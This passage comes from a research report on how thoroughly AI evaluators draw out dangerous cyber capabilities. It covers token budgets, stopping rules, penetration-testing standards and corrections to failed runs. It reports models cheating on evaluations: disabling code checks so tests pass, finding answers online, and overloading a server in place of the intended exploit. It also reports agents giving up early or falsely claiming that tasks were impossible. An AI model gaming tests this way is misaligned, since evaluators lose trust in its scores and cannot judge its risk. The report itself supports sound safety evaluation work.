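An evaluator who repeats one prompt 100 times has an 80% chance of having picked a useless one, and more repetitions won't help. Trying a different approach is therefore much more useful than repeating the same one. For the same reason, the 26% limit applies only to the agent as the evaluator set it up. If a broken tool makes every run fail, an evaluator who sees 1,000 failures can conclude that this agent succeeds less than 0.3% of the time, but learns almost nothing about the model.

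Attempts on a real target can also affect one another. A defender may lock an account after the third wrong password, which makes later attempts harder, or an error message may give the attacker a clue that makes them easier.

AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. This is a sensible way to save money, but an estimate can be precise even when elicitation is poor. An agent with a broken tool fails consistently, so a statistical rule might stop testing it early.

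### What larger token budgets have revealed

Repeating an attempt also achieves nothing if every attempt is too short. AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, to find out how much a longer run improves results. Each ran a selection of its own private cyber tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular 1,000 turns. Both kept long runs within the amount of text a model can take in, which AISI did by condensing the earlier part of the record.

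Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also gained from larger budgets, but less. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. It suggested that a model scoring 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

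That increase would be about 5.4 points each time the number of tokens doubles. If the trend continued, the model would need around 180 million tokens to reach 40% and around 650 million to reach 50%. Nobody knows whether it would continue that far, but at that rate evaluators can't determine how capable the model is simply by buying more tokens. A well-funded attacker might still find the extra points worth paying for.

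AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes later experiments with the same increase in budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. AISI had estimated from the smaller budget that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, but for models released over the past year the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Lyptus Research found a similar effect, according to The Decoder. It put the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex, a measure of the longest tasks the model can handle, at 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

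A fixed token limit hides what agents can do on long tasks in particular, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimates from its own tasks and METR's that when a task takes a person twice as long, the minimum number of tokens for a successful run grows by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. Ten attempts of five million tokens each would have used more tokens in total and failed every time, whatever the pass@10 formula predicted from shorter tasks.

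Even 100 million tokens may not have been enough for The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber attack scenario. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a comparison of seven models, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and 22 steps on average.

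Gains from larger token budgets are less certain outside cybersecurity. In its work with Irregular, AISI noted that METR's results suggest the gains may not hold for all software engineering tasks. But in later experiments, AISI found gains of about 25% on two software benchmarks when it raised the budget from one million to ten million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code or trying an exploit.

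Irregular has proposed choosing a budget using cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when runs are too short to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again as agents spend money on hopeless runs. AISI suggests that evaluators find the budget where it is lowest. But that budget may be well below the one needed to show what the model can do. Suppose runs with a small budget cost $1 and succeed 10% of the time, while runs with a large one cost $8 and succeed 40% of the time. The cost per success is $10 for the small budget and $20 for the large one, so evaluators following this rule would choose the small budget and report a success rate of 10%. A criminal group that expected to steal a million dollars would have little reason to avoid spending the extra $10 per success.

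### When a plateau is real

A curve that levels off is better evidence than a single score, but an evaluator can cause the levelling by accident. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of long records can all flatten a curve, even when the model could do more under different rules.

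The researchers tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added earlier data from two cyber tests. Every model on the five benchmarks used the same simple scaffold, which condensed the agent's record when it passed 130,000 tokens and let the agent submit up to 999 answers. In one condition the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved.

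Repeated submission improved results on all five benchmarks, and feedback on whether an answer was correct mattered most on a software benchmark and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. An evaluator who allowed only one submission might therefore have seen scores level off too soon. However, the score with feedback is the right one to report only if a real user could also tell when an attempt had worked.

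Increasing the token budget by the same amount each time can also mislead an evaluator. If each doubling adds 5.4 points, going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds 5.4 points, the next 10 million adds 3.2, and the 10 million after that adds 2.2. The evaluator will see the gains shrink and may conclude that the model has reached its limit. Doubling the budget each time avoids this mistake, and the evaluator should see at least two doublings without a clear gain before drawing that conclusion.

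A score can also stop rising because the test has no harder tasks left. The longest task in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tests would take a person 12 hours, and AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time, even with 2.5 million tokens. When scores level off near the maximum, the evaluator needs harder tasks.

Agents sometimes stop long before they use up their budget. In a 2026 case study of optimisation tasks, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write instructions for generating poems that would please a hidden judge. The agent could ask for a limited number of the judge's ratings, and as the researchers raised this budget, the agent used a smaller share of it. The researchers then tried two simple changes. They told the agent that high scores were possible and gave it general advice on searching, and whenever it tried to finish, they passed its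 notes to a fresh copy. Together, these changes roughly doubled its score at every budget.

Just telling the agent to work harder was much less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs, it wrote that it had run out of useful ideas, and on average it still had more than half its ratings left. When the researchers made it use 95% of the ratings before finishing, it wasted many of them on prompts it had already tested. A more complicated scaffold, in which one agent managed several others, did not help either.

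The study covers one kind of task and five hidden judges, so "roughly double" is not a general estimate of how much capability evaluators miss. The prompt also told the agent that a nearly perfect solution existed. This was true, but a real evaluator may not know it. An evaluator can still test the same idea easily by telling the server agent that the network has a weakness, whether or not anyone knows of one. If the score rises, the earlier plateau occurred partly because the agent gave up.

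AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest tasks a model can solve levels off as it gets more compute. This would be more useful than a fixed number of tokens, which would soon be out of date. But the plateau would apply only to the scaffold tested, so evaluators would also need to try a different scaffold or ask a team that uses one.

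### The Zero Energy test

With a tighter budget, AISI could have missed what its hardest cyber test so far, Zero Energy, revealed. The test is a simulated company network with strong security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

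*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. If AISI had stopped every run after 12 hours, at least half of each model's successes would have been failures. A limit of $60, which none of AISI's earlier 50-million-token runs reached, would have had a similar effect. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so an evaluator with a tight budget might have seen an occasional success and thought the models unreliable.

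Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence, but only under the conditions of the test. AISI gave the models no internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated defences but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details.

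AISI says readers should treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for what the models can do once inside such a network, since more tokens or better scaffolds might improve those results, but it is less convincing for breaking in from outside, because the setup error made that part easier. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol could have reported that nobody had broken into the network and that the test had taken five months of careful preparation, but neither fact would have shown that the model lacked the ability.

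### METR's evaluations from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, METR had only about ten days to test OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. It found that the two models did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated. But it couldn't confidently set an upper limit on their abilities, because the models reasoned and planned well, a small amount of work on the scaffold had improved their results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

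This evaluation was unfinished by METR's own stopping rule, and METR made that clear. In ten days, it found that the models needed different elicitation but did not have time to do it. But the "fixable" failures are uncertain evidence of hidden ability, because METR defines spurious failures broadly and one of its researchers estimated that only about half of those in earlier models had been fixable with little effort.

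The o1 models were among the first that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, so scaffolds that suited older models worked poorly with them. If evaluators need several weeks to learn how to get good results from a new kind of model, a ten-day test before release may end before they find any dangerous capabilities.

By 2025, METR was using a different method for its main results. It gave people and agents a set of 170 tasks, recorded how long the people took, and fitted a curve to each agent's success rate. If t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's time horizon, the curve has the form

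chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The method needs no judgement about which failures are spurious, but it also makes no correction for them. A token limit that cuts off the longest tasks lowers h directly.

Besides this number, METR cited the steady trend across earlier models when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk in November 2025. That trend would be hard to explain if evaluators were missing a large and growing part of each model's ability. The argument is weaker if they miss about the same share every time, because the trend would then look just as steady.

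In June 2026, METR couldn't produce a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Another month of work on prompts and scaffolds probably wouldn't have produced one. METR needed tasks on which the model couldn't cheat, and tasks long enough to show where it began to fail.

### Whether newer models need less scaffolding

If developers now train models to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, evaluators might get good results without elaborate scaffolds. METR's tests support this, since neither Claude Code nor Codex gave a significant benefit over its own simple scaffolds. McFadyen and colleagues also found encouraging results using one plain scaffold for every model. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models built or repaired their own tools, which an evaluator might once have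 had to do in advance.

But McFadyen and colleagues did not compare their scaffold with more elaborate ones. They chose simple methods to establish a lower bound, so their results don't rule out gains from better scaffolds. AISI and Irregular could not precisely separate the gains due to models from those due to scaffolds. Among recent models, Starace's results for Claude Opus 4.7 depended heavily on the scaffold, and the poem experiment found large gains from small changes with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

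The kind of scaffolding that matters seems to be changing. Evaluators probably gain less than they used to from telling a model how to divide up a task or having several copies debate a plan. They may gain more from giving the agent good memory over very long runs, providing feedback that lets it check its work, and preventing it from finishing too soon. These features are simple, but a run can fail without any one of them.

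A scaffold that worked for one model may not suit the next. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. It did not explain why, and the newer models may in fact be less capable at some of those tasks. An evaluator who sees a drop should try another prompt and scaffold on the affected tasks before concluding that the new model is less capable.

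## What penetration testing standards offer as a template

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. Testers who get in have shown that the system has a weakness, but if they fail, the system may be secure or they may not have tried hard enough. An evaluator whose agent has failed every task faces the same uncertainty. A report of "no way in found" is much stronger evidence of security if five testers spent three months on the system than if one spent an afternoon.

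Security testers have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI evaluators have, and their standards address effort in several ways. Two widely used guides let the customer and the testers decide how much effort to spend. EU financial law sets a minimum. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, gives each attack a score.

### Agreed scope and a fixed end date

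NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008) divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the system's owner and the testers set goals and write rules of engagement, which can limit the tools the testers use and the hours they work. The testers look for possible weaknesses in the discovery phase and check whether they are real in the attack phase. They often return to discovery with what they learned from an attack, much as an evaluator goes back to the scaffold after reading a transcript.

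NIST also covers what testers should know at the start. Testers playing an outsider get little more than a list of network addresses, while those playing an insider get the information and access of an employee or administrator. An elicitation guideline could similarly distinguish evaluators who have only the commercial version of a model from those who also have a helpful-only version.

NIST lists the skills that testers need and prefers practical experience to classroom training, but it doesn't set a minimum number of people or days. If an organisation lacks the resources for its planned tests, it may have to find more, and NIST suggests that it also consider testing less. That is reasonable if the organisation limits its claims to what it tested, since testing two of ten servers reveals little about the other eight.

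*The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES), written by practising testers, gives more guidance on time and money. Its *Pre-engagement Interactions* section advises testers to estimate the length of a test from experience or from records of similar tests, then add 20% for interruptions, so a test that should take 15 working days would get 18. If nothing goes wrong, the testers use the spare days for something useful to the customer, such as returning to a weakness they couldn't exploit earlier. AI evaluators could plan the same way, since faulty test servers and outages at a model's provider can easily use up several days.

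PTES also calls for every project to have a fixed end date. Testers therefore stop when time runs out, even if they still have ideas to try, whereas METR's stopping rule depends on which failures remain. A fixed date suits a business contract, but it makes the result depend heavily on how accurate the original time estimate was.

The price can distort that estimate. In one PTES example, a customer pays a firm $100,000 to test 100 network addresses, or $1,000 each. If the firm also charged $1,000 to test a single application that the customer's business depends on, it would have far more work to do for the money and a motive to do it badly. An evaluator who charges a flat fee per model would have a similar motive to skimp on elicitation for unfamiliar models.

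PTES has announced a second version with levels of intensity. An organisation would decide how sophisticated an adversary it expects, and the testers would work harder on the areas where that matters most. This resembles the comparison between red teams and attackers in NIST's draft on misuse, but the levels would give the customer and the testers a common vocabulary for making that comparison.

### The legal minimum for European financial firms

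The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a stricter model for testing banks and other financial firms. One company researches who might attack the firm and how, and a red team then carries out attacks based on that research. A public authority follows the test throughout. The EU has turned this approach into law with *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which applies to systemically important banks, large payment companies, major stock exchanges and some insurers, among others.

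The rules specify effort in more detail than any of the published guidance on elicitation:

- **Threat intelligence.** An outside provider identifies likely attackers and proposes scenarios. This typically takes about four weeks. The firm chooses at least three scenarios, and no more than one may be speculative.
- **Testers.** An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such tests and at least two other members with two years each. The team must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments between them, and the testers must supply at least five references.
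- **Duration.** The active attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and longer if the size of the firm or the scope of the test calls for it. The firm's test managers, the intelligence provider, the testers and the authority must all agree on when it ends.
- **Help for the testers.** If the red team gets stuck, the firm can give it information or access so that it can go on to the next stage. The European Commission calls this a "leg-up".

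AI evaluators could likewise give a working password to an agent that is stuck at the login page, provided they record that they did so.

The rule on duration specifies 12 calendar weeks but not working hours. Three testers would put in 36 person-weeks if they worked full time, but only about seven if they worked one day a week, and the test would last 12 weeks either way. The authority has some protection against such low effort because it approves the test plan and gets a progress report at least once a week. A guideline for AI evaluators that copied the 12 weeks without the supervision would be much weaker.

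The EU asks for less in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which suggests a minimum of 20 working days for most evaluations, a third of 12 weeks (60 working days). Companies that sign the Code must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The Code calls for outside evaluators to have relevant technical expertise, academic or professional, according to the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). "Relevant" expertise is much more open to dispute than the five years' experience that a bank's regulator can check for in a red team manager.

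### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria takes a different approach and rates the attack itself. The current edition of its evaluation manual is Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), for which *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) collects corrections. Evaluators add up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
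| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, rising to 17 for six months and 19 for longer |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
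| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several kinds of bespoke equipment |

The total is the "attack potential" needed to carry out the attack. A total of 0–9 is Basic, 10–13 Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 Moderate, 20–24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High.

A manufacturer first claims that its product resists attackers up to a certain level. The evaluators list possible attacks, estimate the points for each, and test those they can't settle by analysis alone. The product fails if even one attack at or below the claimed level succeeds. For example, if an attack worth 21 points works on a product that claims to resist High attackers, the product fails.

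The claim also determines how thoroughly the evaluators search for weaknesses. At the higher levels, but not the lower ones, they must check specialist conference papers and university theses for known weaknesses. At the two highest levels, they must also plan a methodical analysis of the product's design in advance. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that the scheme doesn't expect evaluators to test for attacks beyond the level claimed.

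This gives evaluators a useful way to decide how much effort is enough. They first choose the attacker, and their search then has to be thorough enough to support a claim about that attacker. NIST's draft on misuse has the same aim but gives no scale for rating attackers or the thoroughness of the search.

Common Criteria acknowledges that its numbers are "not mathematically proven", and they may need adjusting for different technologies. The manual's worked example gives one attack a single point and places it below Basic, although Basic starts at zero in the table.

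### Scoring an elicitation effort

Nobody designed this table for AI models, so applying it to elicitation is a tentative analogy. Suppose two experts spend three weeks trying to get a model to break into servers. The developer gives them a helpful-only version in confidence. They write their own prompts and scaffold but do no fine-tuning.

| Factor | What the team had | Points | Defensible range |
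|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | Two experts in elicitation | 6 | 6–8 |
| Knowledge of the target | A helpful-only version, shared in confidence | 3 | 0–3 |
| Window of opportunity | Access with the developer's permission | 0 | 0–4 |
| Equipment | Their own scaffold, no fine-tuning | 4 | 0–4 |
| **Total** | | **17** | **10–23** |

The effort scores 17 points, which is Moderate. But the range runs from Enhanced-Basic to High, because several of the factors don't fit well.

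Two experts in the same field count as one, so they would get eight points only if their fields were strictly different, such as machine learning and network security. The closest match for a helpful-only model is "restricted" information, which a developer shares under a confidentiality agreement, though the model isn't really information about the target. A strict reader might give it no points, since the team may have learned nothing about how the model works.

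The window of opportunity is meant to capture how much access an attacker needs and how likely they are to get caught. The evaluators had permission, so they ran no risk of getting caught. An attacker who needed three weeks of access to a closely monitored service would run that risk, so four points would be more suitable. The scaffold counts as specialised equipment if it took substantial programming, but as standard equipment if the team only made small changes to a public one.

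### What 17 points would tell a reader

The meaning of the score depends on whether the agent succeeded. If it broke into the servers, 17 points is an estimate of the effort that was enough, and someone else might need less. For example, the team may have found the decisive prompt on the second day, and an attacker who read about it could use it in minutes. Common Criteria rates what an attack requires, so the evaluators would have to work out which parts of their effort were necessary.

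If the agent failed, readers can see from the score that the search was more than a quick attempt, and can compare it with what a likely attacker could do. A criminal group, for example, might have one expert who can spend six months on the same model, with an ordinary subscription and a custom scaffold. The group would score 17 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, for a total of 27. That is 13 more points than the evaluators for time and three fewer for access to the model. These scores make the difference in effort easier to discuss than just saying that the attacker has "more resources".

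The 10-point difference would not tell the reader how much better the criminals would do. The points aren't units of capability, and no study has shown how a model's success rate changes with each one. The score also leaves out several things that matter a great deal in elicitation:

- **What the team tried.** Two experts who spent three weeks rewording one prompt would get the same points for time and expertise as two who tested ten different approaches.
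- **The number of people.** Ten experts in one field still score six points.
- **Computing.** The table has no line for token budgets.
- **Fine-tuning.** Training a model on a few demonstrations with ordinary rented computers might add no points at all, however much hidden ability it brought out.

An evaluator could therefore raise the score by working longer without doing the one thing most likely to change the result. A reader would learn more from the five entries than from the total, and even more from a list of the methods the team used.

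A table made for AI could fix some of this. Security bodies already adapt the factors to particular technologies. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, includes a factor for access to samples of the device. A version for elicitation might replace knowledge of the target with access to the model, and split equipment into computing, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Someone would then have to test whether different evaluators score the same effort similarly, and whether efforts with higher scores elicit more capability.

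Another option is to fix the effort in advance. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard, EN 17640, that defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work each task takes, so evaluators can plan a test that fits a set period. AI evaluators could agree on a similar list of elicitation tasks, such as writing prompts, building scaffolds and reading transcripts, with a set time for each. This would make evaluations easier to compare, though the list would need regular updating.

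### Proposals to borrow from security testing

Others have proposed applying ideas from security testing to AI, but their proposals don't seem to cover how to score elicitation. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised form of the red teaming that security experts already do. If so, AI evaluators could adopt much of the existing practice instead of inventing their own.

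*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) focuses more on what existing standards lack. A conventional penetration test succeeds when the testers gain access to something they shouldn't, such as an account or a file. Someone who manipulates an AI system may only make it behave in a way that defeats its owner's purposes, and according to the paper, current standards have no clear criterion for when that counts as a penetration. Elicitation has a similar difficulty, because evaluators may disagree on whether a model's advice on a laboratory procedure is good enough to be dangerous. A record of their effort is of limited use without agreement on what it was supposed to achieve.

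*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) looks beyond computer security to nuclear power, where inspectors commonly work on site. Most outside evaluators of AI have instead tested models remotely, through an API. The paper's proposal for on-site assessment mainly concerns developers' internal safeguards, but working on site might also make it easier for evaluators to get the access they need for thorough elicitation.

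### Three objections to the analogy

The most obvious difference is that an owner can repair a flaw in a system and have the testers check the repair. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports on a flaw that let attackers copy the secret keys in some security chips. Some certified products apparently had the flaw and could be recertified only with updated software. A developer can't normally patch a capability this way, because an ability such as breaking into servers stays in the model's weights.

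Evaluators can still borrow the useful part of these standards, the description of effort, because it doesn't depend on what happens after the test. Repair and retesting also make sense for a model's safeguards, which developers can improve. For capabilities, a failure to elicit one goes out of date as elicitation methods improve, although a success stays valid.

The second objection is that attacks get easier too quickly for any score to stay accurate. Suppose that a year after the hypothetical evaluation, a publicly available agent lets one proficient person get the same results from the same helpful-only model in a week. The score would fall from 17 to 7 (one point for time, three for expertise and three for access), and the effort's rating would drop from Moderate to Basic.

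Common Criteria already describes a mild form of this problem, in which people with little expertise can use powerful attack tools once somebody distributes them freely. Evaluators can deal with it partly by dating the score and repeating the assessment. If the last search of public vulnerability databases is 30 or more days old when an evaluation reaches its final stage, the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security asks for a new one. An AI evaluator could likewise check for new scaffolds and prompting methods shortly before publishing a result.

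The points would need updating too. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) is one possible source of data, since it estimates how much current models could reduce the effort each phase of an attack takes. It is meant to help security teams imitate attackers who use AI, but a body maintaining an effort scale could use similar estimates to decide when a task no longer needs an expert. If the effort required falls faster than the body can revise the scale, the body would do better to record raw facts, such as hours, tokens and methods, instead of points.

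The third objection is that there are too few evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred full-time employees work specifically on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI, mostly at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. The specialised auditing organisations it identifies are all in the United States and the United Kingdom. By comparison, conventional security auditing is a mature profession with established certificates and many firms to choose from.

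Requiring five years' experience of eliciting dangerous capabilities would exclude nearly everybody, since METR published its guidelines only in March 2024. The European Commission has foreseen a shortage of qualified testers even in finance. In exceptional circumstances, a financial firm may hire testers who don't meet every requirement if it takes and records steps to reduce the resulting risks. The EU's AI Code has a broader exception, which the Future of Life Institute notes lets a company go without outside evaluators if it fails to find any after reasonable efforts. The financial rule seems better suited to elicitation, because the test still takes place and the reader can see where the team fell short of the requirements.

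Accreditation could begin with a practical test, such as recovering a password-locked model's hidden ability. This would show more about candidates' skill than their years of service. The test would have to change often, or candidates would learn to beat its particular kind of lock.

### Tests that only satisfy a rule

AI evaluators who copy these standards may also copy their faults. PTES has testers ask early whether the customer needs the test to meet a compliance requirement. A customer who wants the test only for compliance has reason to prefer a narrow scope, a low price and a report with few findings. An AI developer that needs a low capability score to release its product has similar incentives.

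A minimum can make this worse if people treat it as a target. If a guideline asked for three weeks and two experts, some developers would commission exactly that and stop, even if the last week had produced large improvements. The EU's financial rules make this harder because an authority must approve the scope and test plan and can reject the testers. After the test, the firm must explain the root cause of each weakness and plan how to fix it. Few authorities have comparable powers over AI evaluation.

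New laws could create a market for compliance testing before good standards exist. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It also requires them to publish their approach to outside assessments of catastrophic risk. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its published approach without checking whether anyone had elicited the model's capabilities well.

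Even a serious, well-specified test can miss what it is meant to find. The EUCLEAK flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. Those evaluations had far more established methods and qualified staff than AI evaluations have today. A high score for effort would be good evidence that a team had searched hard, but it could still have searched in the wrong place.

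## Whether evaluators may correct failures on the final test

Suppose an evaluator has finished tuning an agent that breaks into servers. On one task in the held-out final test, the agent finds the right password and then waits for permission that nobody will give. METR treats waiting for approval as a spurious failure, so it would let the evaluator repair the run or count it as a success. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators not to look at the evaluation set during tuning, and changing the agent after reading the failed run means tuning it on the final test.

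The network does allow some corrections. It wants evaluators to read transcripts of failed runs, document any problems and decide whether to rerun the affected part of the evaluation. A crashed server or a scoring error would presumably qualify, so the two publishers mostly agree about bugs. They disagree about faults in the agent's behaviour. METR corrects these in the score it is about to report, while the network leaves them for later iterations of the protocol. METR also allows evaluators to count a failed run as a success without repeating it, which the network does not.

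### The argument for each rule

METR's rule guards against missing a capability:

1. The score should estimate what other people could get from the model with moderate further work.
2. Some failures on the final test have causes that those people would quickly remove.
3. The development tasks do not reveal all of these causes in advance.
4. An uncorrected score is therefore too low, and a developer who relies on it may release a model that is more dangerous than it seems.

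This argument works only if evaluators can tell which failures are easy to remove. When METR tried to repair ten runs that looked easy to fix, only four then succeeded.

The network's rule guards against inflated scores:

1. A held-out score is a fair estimate of performance on new tasks only if the test tasks had no influence on the agent or the marking.
2. Evaluators who repair failures let the test tasks influence one or both.
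3. They search the failures for excuses and examine the successes less closely, so most of their mistakes raise the score.
4. A corrected score is therefore too high, by an unknown amount.

Even if the uncorrected score is a fair estimate, it describes the agent the evaluator happened to build, including any faults an attacker could fix in an hour. That is acceptable for comparing two products, but a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards has more reason to care about how the agent would perform with those faults fixed.

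### How large each error can be

In the earlier example of 50 runs, suppose the reviewer mistakes three of the 12 real failures for spurious ones and counts them as successes. The corrected score rises from 64% to 70%. Mistaking three spurious failures for real ones would cancel this out, but a reviewer who wants a particular answer will not make both mistakes equally often.

Leaving the final test untouched does not make the score precise. If an evaluator holds out 20 of 100 tasks and the agent solves half of them, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

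1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.22,

so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Each task is also worth five points, and a single unrepaired bug that spoils two tasks can lower the score by ten.

With so few tasks, the error due to chance is larger than a six-point labelling error. But a larger test reduces only the error due to chance. If the reviewer keeps mislabelling failures at the same rate, the two errors are about equal at 270 independent tasks, and the labelling error is larger beyond that.

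Rerunning only the failed tasks introduces another error. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks and fails ten, and the evaluator then makes a "repair" that does nothing. Rerunning the ten failures will produce about five successes by luck, raising the score from 50% to about 75%. The evaluator can avoid this by running the repaired agent on every task, including those it solved before. Repeating only the affected runs is fair when a crash was unrelated to the agent's performance.

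### Failures that reveal little about ability

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a 2025 AISI study, shows that a pass rate can leave out much of what happened in a test. AISI ran nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, ten times each, and examined the 6,390 transcripts. The researchers read a sample of failed runs by hand, then used keywords, message counts and another language model to search for the same problems.

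One model, B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. Those transcripts ran to about 800 messages each, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of an apology and a refusal. B4 usually sent these messages through the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. All of these runs were counted as ordinary failures in the pass rate, and the researchers concluded that they could not tell whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

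Other models also gave up. On a sample of unsolved tasks, three of them claimed that the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20–60% of their messages. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the evaluators had set it to "high". UK AISI's summary of the study, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, reports that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns despite instructions to call one in every turn.

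METR would probably call most of these failures spurious, but they are harder to correct than to find. Suppose a model succeeds in 25% of its attempts and refuses in another 30%. Its score is 25% if the refusals count as failures, 36% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 55% if they count as successes. Leaving them out assumes that the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest, and counting them as successes assumes that the model would have solved every one. Testing a helpful-only version of the model would give a better estimate than any of these calculations. AISI did not fix the refusals and repeat the runs, so its study shows that such failures can be common but not how much fixing them would have raised the scores.

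Sometimes a recorded failure comes from an error in the grading. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a grader that marked conversations only if they ended in one of two ways and recorded the others as failures. Fixing this raised one scaffold's accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed its gap with a rival. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring bug in METR's software tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both publishers would allow evaluators to correct errors like these, but evaluators would find them only by examining the final runs.

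### Successes that reveal little about ability

Examining only the failures would miss successes that came from cheating. If two of the 20 original successes in the 50-run example did, correcting for both problems would give a score of 60%, not 64%.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), used a language model to search the US institute's old transcripts for cases of cheating, then checked the successful ones by hand. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. The model either finds the solution somewhere it should not have looked or satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

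| Test | How models cheated | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Overloaded the server instead of using the flaw | 4.8% |

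These are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. CAISI reports that GPT-5 solved three Cybench runs with online answers and o3 solved one this way, while o4-mini passed five SWE-bench tasks with code that would not have fixed the problem. On one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap the server in an endless loop, but it instead sent random data until the server stopped responding.

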